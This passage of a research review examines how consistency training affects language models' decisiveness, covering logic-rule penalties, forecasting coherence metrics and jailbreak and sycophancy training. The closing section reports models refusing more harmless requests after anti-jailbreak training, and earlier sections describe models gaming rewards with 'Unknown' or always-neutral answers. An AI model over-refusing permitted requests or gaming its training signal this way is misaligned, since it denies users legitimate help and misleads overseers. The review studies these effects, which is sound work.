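They conclude that their training does not harm fluency. This is fair relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which more than doubled perplexity, but the logic-trained 7B models still ended up with perplexity 19% to 28% above the original. For a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, they report a perplexity of exactly 78.22 both before and after training, which would be surprising given that its factuality rose from 0.45 to 0.73. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also can't show whether a model's yes/no answers became firmer, because it also rises when a model becomes confident in the wrong words.

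Their closest measure of decisiveness was a count of answers on EntailmentBank, a set of science statements not used in training. A reply counted as "neither" if it was not one of the two allowed words.

| Model | Yes | No | Neither | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | 1,188 | 6 | 1,441 | 615 | 1,742 | 278 |
| Negations | 2,538 | 0 | 97 | 940 | 0 | 1,695 |
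| Implications and facts | 2,557 | 0 | 78 | 2,441 | 194 | 0 |
| Both | 2,079 | 486 | 70 | 874 | 1,756 | 5 |

In five of the six comparisons with the untrained model, training sharply reduced the number of replies that gave neither answer. In the sixth, which tested the negation model with "true" and "false", the number rose from 278 to 1,695. A drop could mean that the model became more decisive, or only that it learned the answer format.

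Every statement in this set is true, so a model that always said "yes" would get every answer right and satisfy every implication. The implication model's consistency scores of 0.96 to 0.99 on these statements are therefore weaker evidence of consistency. The model trained on both kinds of rule had become much more consistent on BeliefBank, but its verdicts on these science statements still depended on the answer word. It accepted 79% of them when the word for accepting was "yes", but only 33% when it was "true".

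No table in either paper reports the probabilities behind the answers, their entropy or their calibration. The training used those probabilities at every step, so the researchers could have reported them with little extra work. The probability a LoCo-LM gave to a "yes" answer could have risen from 60% to 99%, or fallen from 99% to 60%, without changing any of the scores.

### The rise of "neutral"

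An earlier experiment shows a model taking the easy way to comply. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, trained BERT, an early Google language model, to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). One of their rules is that if sentence P entails sentence H, and H contradicts sentence Z, then P contradicts Z.

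They turned rules into penalties with fuzzy logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "if" with arithmetic on probabilities. For a simple rule "if A then B", where a and b are the probabilities the model gives A and B, the penalty is zero when b is at least a, and ln a − ln b otherwise. Unlike the semantic loss, the penalty is therefore zero when both probabilities are 0.5. They combined the penalties with ordinary training on labelled pairs and also applied them to unlabelled image captions.

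On 100,000 new pairs of captions, "neutral" answers rose from 60,473 to 83,670, while "contradiction" fell from 18,679 to 4,685 and "entailment" from 20,848 to 11,645. A model that calls every pair neutral breaks none of the rules, because each rule applies only if at least one pair is labeled entailment or contradiction. Li, Gupta and colleagues warn that without any labels in training, the penalties for breaking the rules can push every answer to "neutral".

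The model became only slightly better at following the rule about P, H and Z, and broke it less often mainly because the rule applied to far fewer caption triples. The share of all triples that broke the rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2%. But when the model predicted that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it still failed to draw the conclusion 46.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% before. Dividing the share of all triples that broke the rule by this failure rate gives the share to which the rule applied, which fell from about 3.6% to about 0.4%.

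Other rules brought real improvement. One is that if P contradicts H, H must also contradict P. Before the logical training, BERT broke this rule in 60% of the cases where it predicted a contradiction in at least one direction. The reported counts imply that the rate fell to about 24% after the training.

It is unclear whether the extra "neutral" answers were mistakes. The researchers paired captions at random within a topic, so most pairs may have been unrelated, and the pairs had no labels to check the answers against. Accuracy on the two labelled test sets was almost the same with the rules (90.2% and 84.2%) as with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning (90.3% and 84.0%). But the three answers are equally common in those test sets, so the results are a poor guide to accuracy on pairs that are mostly neutral.

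This is the clearest sign in this line of work that logical training can make answers less committal. But Li, Gupta and colleagues report only the labels the model chose, without its confidence in them, so it could have been 99% sure of each "neutral".

### Other early experiments

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, trained a model on questions that compare things, such as which planet the sun would look larger from. They added reversed versions of the questions ("smaller" for "larger") with the opposite answers, and penalised the model when it gave the correct answers to the two versions different probabilities. On QuaRel, a set of these questions, violations of the logical rules fell from 19.2% to 10.3%, and accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.0%.

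Much of the gain came from the extra labelled questions rather than the penalty. On WIQA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the extra questions alone cut rule-breaking from 12.0% to 6.0%, and adding the penalty lowered it only to 5.8%. The penalty alone lowered it to 11.4%.

The researchers give probabilities for five sample questions from WIQA. The model's chosen answers had an average probability of 0.70 with the extra questions alone and 0.91 once the penalty was added. This suggests that the penalty made the model more confident, and it also corrected one wrong answer. But five examples picked to illustrate the method can't establish a general effect. It would also have been useful to know how often the model chose "no effects", which WIQA allows as an answer, but the researchers report only accuracy and rule-breaking.

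Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, studied consistency across rewordings instead of logical rules. They asked BERT to fill in missing facts, such as a country's capital, using several phrasings of each fact. They then trained it to give similar probabilities across phrasings, with a second loss term that continued its original training in predicting missing words.

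| Model | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, before training | 58.2% | 45.6% |
| Consistency penalty and anchor term | 64.0% | 47.4% |
| Anchor term only | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Consistency penalty only | 80.8% | 16.9% |
| Most common answer every time | 100% | 24.4% |

Without the anchor, the model became much more consistent, but its accuracy fell below that of a method that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. This resembles the collapse in the MedGemma study, where Sadanandan and Behzadan also trained only on agreement between rewordings. Elazar and colleagues did not report the entropy of the answers, so the model may have put high probability on a few wrong answers or spread its probability over many answers.

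### Consistency without giving up beliefs

Models can also become more coherent by training on their own writing, without an added logical penalty. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small T5 language models from scratch on artificial texts and worked out how strongly each model believed various statements. These beliefs were inconsistent at first, but as the models generated new texts and trained on them, the beliefs gradually came to fit the laws of probability and the logical rules.

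Their metrics measure how far beliefs violate these constraints, so violations could in principle drop because beliefs became weaker. A companion study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), found that coherence and informativeness grew together. The models did not resolve their inconsistencies by "giving up more and more beliefs", and self-training also corrected confidence that had been too high or too low overall.

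The companion study also offers an explanation for the original inconsistency. A pre-trained model's belief in a sentence reflects the share of texts that support it, and these shares can be inconsistent even if every author is consistent. If one author believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B, then two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". A model that follows the majority on each sentence will therefore contradict itself. Self-training helped most where the initial beliefs were most inconsistent.

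This result counts against the idea that models must become vague to become consistent, but it comes from small models and artificial texts. In that study, "informativeness" also seems to mean how much a model's beliefs commit it to, which is closer to decisiveness than to accuracy.

### Rules that are easy to satisfy

How much a consistency score reveals depends on the rule. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, point out that a model giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would keep "if A then B" 75% of the time. Learning that such a rule holds provides only 0.415 bits of information, whereas learning that exactly one of two statements is true provides 1 bit. They correct for chance with

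$$\rho = \frac{P - P_0}{1 - P_0}$$

where P is the probability that the model keeps the rule and P₀ is the figure for a model that gives everything 0.5. A score of 0 therefore means no better than a completely undecided model.

The correction detects flat answers, but not answers that satisfy a rule by denying its premise. In the daffodil example, the model starts with a = 0.9 for "a daffodil is a flower" and b = 0.3 for "a daffodil is mortal", which scores −1.52. Raising b to 0.9 increases the score to 0.64, but lowering a to 0.1 increases it to 0.72, so denying that a daffodil is a flower scores slightly better than learning that it is mortal.

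Richardson and colleagues also found that larger models can do worse on such rules. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model beat chance on 79.7% of "if A then B" rules, while the largest they tested did so on 45.2%. The smallest model tended to give the broader statement ("a golden retriever is a mammal") a higher probability than the specific one ("a golden retriever is a dog"), and the largest tended to do the reverse. They caution that this doesn't mean the larger models are worse at reasoning overall.

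They tested existing models and left training with these scores to future work. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities are incoherent. This objective would apply directly to the probabilities, which most of the experiments on logical rules did not report.

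## Do forecasts move towards 50% when they are made coherent?

A language model answers a forecasting question, such as whether a candidate will win an election, with a probability. If the model became less decisive, its forecasts would cluster around 50%. Forecasts can be coherent without doing this, because giving an event and its opposite 95% and 5% is as consistent with the laws of probability as giving them 50% each. Whether forecasts move towards or away from 50% depends on the contradictions they started with. Unfortunately, researchers usually report the size of the contradictions rather than the spread of the forecasts.

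### A forecaster that always says 50%

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing forecasts against logical rules, because nobody can check the forecasts until the events happen. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They found GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 very inconsistent. The sporting records the models predicted, for instance, did not improve steadily from one year to the next.

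A noncommittal forecaster could pass both these tests by giving 50% to both questions about Argentina and predicting the same record for every year. Fluri and colleagues only tested existing models, so their findings don't show how making a model more consistent would change its forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten checks. In the table, F is the forecast probability, and "Q if P" means Q happens given that P does.

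| Check | Rule | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | passes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P reworded) | passes |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) when P implies Q | passes |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | passes |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | passes |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | passes |
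| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P if Q) × F(Q) + F(P if not Q) × F(not Q) | passes |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | fails (0.5 against 1) |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | fails (0.25 against 0.5) |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q if P) × F(R if P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | fails (0.125 against 0.5) |

The always-0.5 model from the earlier toy example therefore passes seven of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues mention three of the seven (Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence), and the other four follow from the rules. They expect it to be hard to pass many different checks "without a consistent world model".

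But consistent forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose a forecaster treats every basic event as an independent coin flip. It gives 0.5 to P, 0.5 to Q, 0.25 to "P and Q", 0.75 to "P or Q", and 0.25 to "Q but not P". These forecasts pass the But check (0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25) and the Cond check (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). They also pass the other eight checks, because any set of forecasts from a single probability distribution does. Adding checks stops a forecaster from giving 50% to combinations of events, but it can still give 50% to every basic event.

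A fair measure of decisiveness has to use only the basic questions. The coin-flip forecaster's answers about "P and Q" are 0.25 away from one half, so averaging over all the questions would make it look fairly decisive.

### What a contradiction costs

To put a number on a contradiction, Paleka and colleagues imagine that the forecaster has to accept bets at its own probabilities. The violation score, or arbitrage metric, is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee however the events turn out. The forecaster adjusts its prices as the trader bets, following a logarithmic rule, which keeps the profit finite. If a is the forecast for P and b is the forecast for "not P", the score is

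$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

The score is zero whenever a and b add up to 1. Otherwise, it depends on the values of a and b as well as on how far their sum is from 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss the correct total by 0.1 and score about 0.010, roughly the level at which Paleka and colleagues start counting a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss by 0.1, but they score about 0.057.

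If this score were used as a training penalty, it could push forecasts towards or away from 50%, depending on how the model's errors behave. If the errors stay the same size in probability as the forecasts move, the penalty could favour forecasts near 50%, because it penalises errors of a given size less there. If they stay the same size in margin, it would favour forecasts further from 50%, as with the rewording penalty in the X-ray study.

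A forecaster that always answers 0.5 fails three of the ten checks but still has a low average score, where lower means more consistent. It scores 0.170 on But, 0.069 on Cond, 0.185 on CondCond and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.042. That is better than the average of 0.06 that Paleka and colleagues report for o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini did somewhat better than the constant forecaster, scoring 0.030 on questions drawn from news articles.

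The checks that the constant forecast fails are also among the better indicators of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' violation scores with their Brier scores. On the news questions, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.75 for But, Cond and CondCond, 0.54 for And, and between −0.36 and 0.21 for the other six. The pattern was somewhat different on questions from prediction sites, where Cond reached 0.92 but But dropped to 0.20. The researchers tested few forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

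### Repairing a contradictory pair

The simplest way to make forecasts for P and "not P" coherent is to shift both by the same amount until they add up to 1. In two example pairs, the forecasts start at the same average distance from one half, but the shift affects the pairs differently.

| Forecasts for P and "not P" | Smallest repair | Mean distance from one half | Repair under the arbitrage metric |
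|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.4 | falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | stays at 0.3 | 0.82 and 0.18 |

In the first example, the model gives P a probability of 0.9 but also gives "not P" 0.7, which implies only 0.3 for P. These two forecasts for P lie on opposite sides of one half, so their average, 0.6, is close to one half. In the second example, the direct forecast is 0.9 and the implied one is 0.7. Both favour P, so their average, 0.8, is as far from one half as the two forecasts are on average.

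Repair therefore moves forecasts towards 50% when the model gives both sides a probability above 50%, or both a probability below it. When the two forecasts favour the same side and differ only in strength, repair leaves average decisiveness unchanged. The repair that Paleka and colleagues derive averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities. It moves the first pair slightly less towards 50%, and moves the second slightly further from 50%, to a mean distance of 0.32.

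The flattening in the first example improves the Brier score averaged over both questions, whether or not P occurs. The average falls from 0.25 to 0.16 if P occurs and from 0.45 to 0.36 if it doesn't. But the improvement is guaranteed only for the average, and the error on a single question can rise. The forecast for P drops from 0.9 to 0.6, so if P occurs, the squared error on that question rises from 0.01 to 0.16.

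Other checks push forecasts away from 0.5. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to P, to "Q but not P" and to "P or Q", the arbitrage repair changes these to one third, one third and two thirds. On the Cond check, forecasts of 0.5 for P, "Q if P" and "P and Q" become about 0.58, 0.63 and 0.37.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built these repairs into ArbitrageForecaster, a system wrapped around GPT-4o-mini. Given a question, the system writes a logically related one, such as its negation, and asks the model for a forecast on each. It then calculates the consistent probabilities that the imaginary trader would choose and returns the one for the original question. This is not consistency training, because the system changes the model's outputs but not its weights. It still shows how removing a particular contradiction affects forecasts.

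One round of repair doesn't make the forecasts fully consistent, because the system repairs each forecast using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The system changes the first forecast to about 0.55 after comparing it with the second, but changes the second to about 0.65 after comparing it with the third. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the process for up to four rounds. They tried only three of the checks, partly because they estimate that four rounds with all ten would cost about $2,500 per question.

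The table gives violation scores on the news questions after four rounds, with the calculated scores of a constant 0.5 for comparison.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Repaired on Negation | Repaired on Paraphrase | Repaired on ExpEvidence | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0 |
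| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.170 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| CondCond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.185 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.25 |

Each repair made the forecasts more consistent on the check it targeted. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. That is fair for the three repairs taken together, but their results differed a good deal. Repairing on Negation made the forecasts less consistent overall and less accurate. The other two repairs improved accuracy, lowering the Brier score by about 0.01, perhaps because averaging several forecasts removes some noise.

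The Negation results look partly like a move towards 50%. Violations fell on Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, which a forecaster that always answers 0.5 would pass, and rose on But, Cond and CondCond, which it would fail. The Brier score also moved towards 0.25, the score that forecaster would get. But a move to 50% can't fully explain the results, because violations also rose on And, which a constant 0.5 passes, and Cond ended up much worse than it would be for a constant 0.5.

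A narrower explanation fits better. Forecasts for "P and Q" are usually low. If the model also gave a low probability to the negation of "P and Q", the repair would have pulled the forecast for "P and Q" up towards one half, making it too high relative to the separate forecasts for P and Q. That would violate the And, But, Cond and CondCond checks. This is a conjecture, because Paleka and colleagues published violation scores and Brier scores for these runs but not the spread of the forecasts.

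They suggest that developers could also train a model on its own repaired forecasts, round after round. Judging by the Negation results, this would teach GPT-4o-mini to imitate forecasts worse than the ones it already makes. They recognise that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. To counter this, they propose drawing checks at random for each question and having a second model search for checks that the first will fail. Both would make 50% a poor answer for combined events, but the coin-flip forecaster would pass any valid check the second model found.

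### Training for stable beliefs

Coherence can also apply to the same question over time. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow, without knowing what tomorrow's news will be, should be more confident now. Probability theorists call this the martingale property, and *Martingale Score* (2025) states it informally as the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a belief update. The language models tested broke this rule, because the direction of their updates could be predicted from their earlier beliefs. The researchers use such violations to detect entrenchment, in which a model updates in favour of what it already believed.

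Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to obey this rule on multiple-choice questions rather than forecasts of events. They ask a model to answer the same question many times in a row, with each new answer depending on the earlier ones. After each answer they read off the probabilities that the model gives to the options. If θₙ stands for those probabilities after n answers, the rule is

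$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

Given the answers A₁ to Aₙ so far, the model's average belief k answers later should equal its belief now, because it receives no outside information between answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers to a common-sense question and then settled. Kim and colleagues mostly removed the drift by sampling five separate answers beforehand and putting them in the prompt. They also fine-tuned models with a self-consistency loss intended to give them settled beliefs from the start.

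The rule does not favour flat or firm beliefs. A model that always gives every option equal probability obeys it, and so does a model that is always certain of option A. Beliefs can also become firmer, as long as nobody can foresee the direction. For example, a belief of 0.5 that moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance still averages 0.5. How the training affects decisiveness depends on where a model's beliefs settle compared with where they began. Kim and colleagues summarise their results as less drift and better calibration with no loss of accuracy, but none of these shows whether the answers became flatter or firmer.

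### Training on what happened

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for training forecasters on a much larger scale in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They worry that a model can often earn rewards for correct forecasts without reasoning well, and they propose additional rewards to counter this. Andrews (2026) describes these additional rewards as consistency-based in *Revealed Rationality*.

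Lee and colleagues cite a forecasting contest for AI systems on the website Metaculus as evidence that consistency can help. The winning system considered related possibilities along with the question it had to answer. For example, when asked whether negative economic growth would first occur in the autumn, it also asked about the summer and the winter. The system improved forecasts while answering questions, without consistency training. Lee and colleagues' position paper proposes the rewards but doesn't test them, so it has no data on the spread of forecasts after training.

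In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on the outcomes of events and then measured its consistency. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended on what had happened and contained no term for consistency. If the true probabilities of events are coherent, a model that learns to match them should also become more coherent.

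The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was somewhat more consistent than the original, with an average violation score 15% lower on the ten checks.

| Check | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
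| Average of all ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

A second measure, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, improved by only 4%. Chandak and colleagues give the two improvements as 44% and 19% in their main text, but these figures do not match their detailed results.

A drift towards 50% would have produced nearly the opposite pattern, with smaller violations of Negation and larger violations of But and Cond. The training may have moved the forecasts further from 50%, which could account for some of the rise on Negation because the arbitrage metric gives a higher score to a given gap near 0 and 1. A wider gap between the two forecasts would also raise the Negation score. The consistency results include only violation scores, not the spread of the yes/no forecasts behind them, so we can't choose between these explanations.

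Chandak and colleagues did find a loss of commitment in another part of their work, but it was unrelated to consistency. For open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, the model names one answer and gives a probability q that it is right. One version of the reward, a form of Brier score, was 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown", with a probability close to zero, in about 40% of samples.

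A reward for honest probabilities can teach a model to answer "Unknown" on hard questions, because giving its best guess adds almost nothing to its reward. If the guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model honestly reports 10%, its average reward is 0.01. If it answers "Unknown" with a probability of zero, its reward is exactly 0. Chandak and colleagues largely prevented this by adding a reward of 1 for each correct answer, which raises the average for the honest guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved.

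### What coherence leaves open

Andrews considers what a developer would gain by penalising incoherence directly. Andrews's argument rests on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of forecasts fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. A penalty based on Dutch books therefore covers every requirement of coherence for the questions asked, whereas a list of ten checks covers only some of them.

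The theorem does not specify which distribution the forecasts fit. Andrews stresses that a model could pass with arbitrary beliefs, and that it could be coherent but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated on many events but incoherent. Andrews therefore proposes using the penalty only alongside other training signals. The paper is theoretical and reports no training experiment, so it has no data on how spread out the forecasts would be after training.

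Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the measure to existing models. They calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i\big)$$

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, bᵢ is the trader's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and the indicator is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, measured by the largest change to any single forecast. The pair 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.3 because the smallest repair moves each forecast by 0.3. Unlike the logarithmic metric, this one gives the pair 0.5 and 0.6 the same score as the pair 0.89 and 0.01 (0.05), so a model gains nothing by keeping its errors near 50%.

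Coherence does not discourage overconfidence. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is almost certainly wrong but is still "perfectly coherent".

They asked fifteen models to forecast a stock's next-day return from its previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and the models forecast all 14 events that these ranges can define, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

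That correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the coherent models used more information about the stocks. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who ignored the 60 days of data and gave the same textbook probabilities for every stock would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Those forecasts would also be perfectly coherent. A model could therefore do well on both measures by giving base rates. Distinguishing such a model from one that used the data would require knowing how much its forecasts varied from stock to stock, which Andrews and Sarkar do not report.

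Their tests with irrelevant remarks suggest how "yes to both" contradictions might arise. GPT-OSS-120B became much more incoherent when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If the remark pulls the forecast for an event towards 70%, and does the same to the forecast for its opposite in another session, the two add up to more than 100%. Training that removed this contradiction would rightly move the forecasts towards 50%, because the confidence came from a remark that contained no information.

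GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, without further training, when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all 14 events in a single query. They think this suggests developers could improve coherence by rewarding models for reasoning about related events together. Because the model forecast the same events both separately and together, comparing the average distance from 50% would show whether the coherent forecasts were closer to 50%, but Andrews and Sarkar report only the change in incoherence.

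## Does training a model to ignore misleading prompts make it refuse more?

A user who mentions a wrong answer can lead a model to repeat it, which researchers call sycophancy. Text added to a harmful request, called a jailbreak, can get a model to comply when it would have refused the plain request. Consistency training can teach models to ignore both. In the main experiment on jailbreaks, it also made models refuse more harmless requests, but every example in the training data was a refusal.

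### Copying the response to a clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to answer a prompt with misleading text as it originally answered the plain one. Irpan and colleagues call these the wrapped prompt and the clean prompt. If y is the response to the clean prompt, recorded before training, BCT minimises

$$-\sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

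Here yₜ is the t-th piece of the recorded response, and p_θ is the probability that the model in training gives it.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity instead of its words. At each layer, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. ACT pulls the activations on the wrapped prompt towards those that the original model had on the clean prompt:

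$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\text{init},t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2$$

In this formula, h is the list of activations at position t and layer l. The average covers all layers, but only the text that both prompts end with, because training on every position was unstable. ACT uses only prompts, so it never trains the model on the wording of a response.

Both methods train the model toward fixed targets taken from the original model. This rules out the trivial solutions that spoiled training on agreement alone. A model that spread its probability evenly would fit the recorded responses badly, and so would one that always gave the same answer, as long as the recorded responses differ.

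BCT's effect on confidence depends on how researchers record the responses. Suppose the original model gives an answer 60% of the time. If they sample responses at random, a model that fits them perfectly will also give that answer 60% of the time. If they record only the most likely response, BCT pushes the model towards giving that answer 100% of the time.

### Fewer answers to harmless requests

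For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where a model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. They measured how often models complied with harmful requests on ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and part of WildJailbreak, which contain requests that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

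The table compares BCT and ACT with direct preference optimization (DPO) and ordinary fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. DPO makes the response to the clean prompt more likely and the model's original response to the wrapped prompt less likely. The ordinary fine-tuning used refusals from an older model, so it doesn't count as consistency training.

| Training | Harmful compliance, ClearHarm | Harmful compliance, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
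|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The two sets of harmless requests are small, with 86 items in XSTest and 105 in WildJailbreak. The percentages imply that BCT raised the number of refusals from 9 to 19 on XSTest and from 2 to 28 on WildJailbreak. On XSTest, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of requests answered before and after training overlap. On WildJailbreak they are far apart (95.2% to 100% before, 64.4% to 81.7% after), so chance can't explain the whole increase in refusals. Ordinary users would probably see a smaller effect, because few of their requests look harmful.

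A second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues labelled 104 responses to harmless requests themselves and agreed with the judge on 79% of them. They had picked hard cases, where the judge rated two trained models differently, so agreement on typical responses is probably higher. The judge did not assess answer quality, so a vague answer counted the same as a useful one.

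The size of the increase also depends on which training run the researchers reported. They tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on other test sets. Some other BCT runs lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety.

### A taught answer that spread

A model can pass a consistency check by refusing everything, but these experiments trained refusal directly. Every training example had a refusal as its target, so a model that refused all requests would fit the data as well as one that refused only harmful ones. The extra refusals are best understood as spillover from this training. They differ from abstaining on uncertain questions, which developers can train separately.

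Training on an older model's refusals had the same side effect without any consistency training, which supports this reading. On Gemma 3 27B, it lowered the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the model answered from 97.1% to 69.9%, while BCT lowered it only to 89.4%.

The side effect was smaller on all four Gemma models than on Gemini. Each cell below gives the share of harmless requests the model answered, first on XSTest and then on WildJailbreak.

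| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.8%, 95.2% | 67.4%, 92.2% | 69.8%, 93.3% | 64.0%, 88.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.4%, 93.3% | 72.1%, 90.5% | 75.6%, 95.2% | 73.3%, 88.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5%, 98.1% | 86.0%, 92.4% | 89.5%, 100% | 86.0%, 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.0%, 97.1% | 93.0%, 89.4% | 94.2%, 100% | 86.0%, 76.2% |

ACT caused almost no over-refusal on these models. In some cases this may be because ACT had little effect. Gemma 3 4B still complied with 72.4% of the harmful ClearHarm requests, down from 88.8%. But on Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut compliance with harmful requests from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. So a model can learn to resist jailbreaks without refusing more in general. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT makes a model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but also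 makes it miss some harmful ones.

The researchers also expect that adding harmless requests that look harmful, paired with proper answers, to the training data would solve the over-refusal problem. Developers normally include such examples, but the researchers left them out to compare the methods in isolation. Their expectation is plausible, since a model that refused everything would no longer fit the training data, but they did not test it, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain would remain.

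In the sycophancy experiments, the training targets were answers to multiple-choice questions instead of refusals, and accuracy mostly held. After BCT, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell from 90.3% to 89.1%, while the four Gemma models gained between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points. ACT lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on Gemini and Gemma 2 2B and raised it slightly on the other three models. A model that often declined to choose an option would lose accuracy, so a large rise in refusals is unlikely. By comparison, when BCT used the jailbreak data, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 85.4%, about five points below the original model.

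Accuracy can't show whether the answers became firmer, but Irpan and colleagues noticed a difference in style after the jailbreak training. Gemini sometimes refused directly and sometimes played along without providing the harmful information. The ACT version played along more often and explained its refusals more. The researchers suggest that BCT lowers the entropy of responses because it trains on exact wording, but they did not measure this.

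### Training on fresh responses

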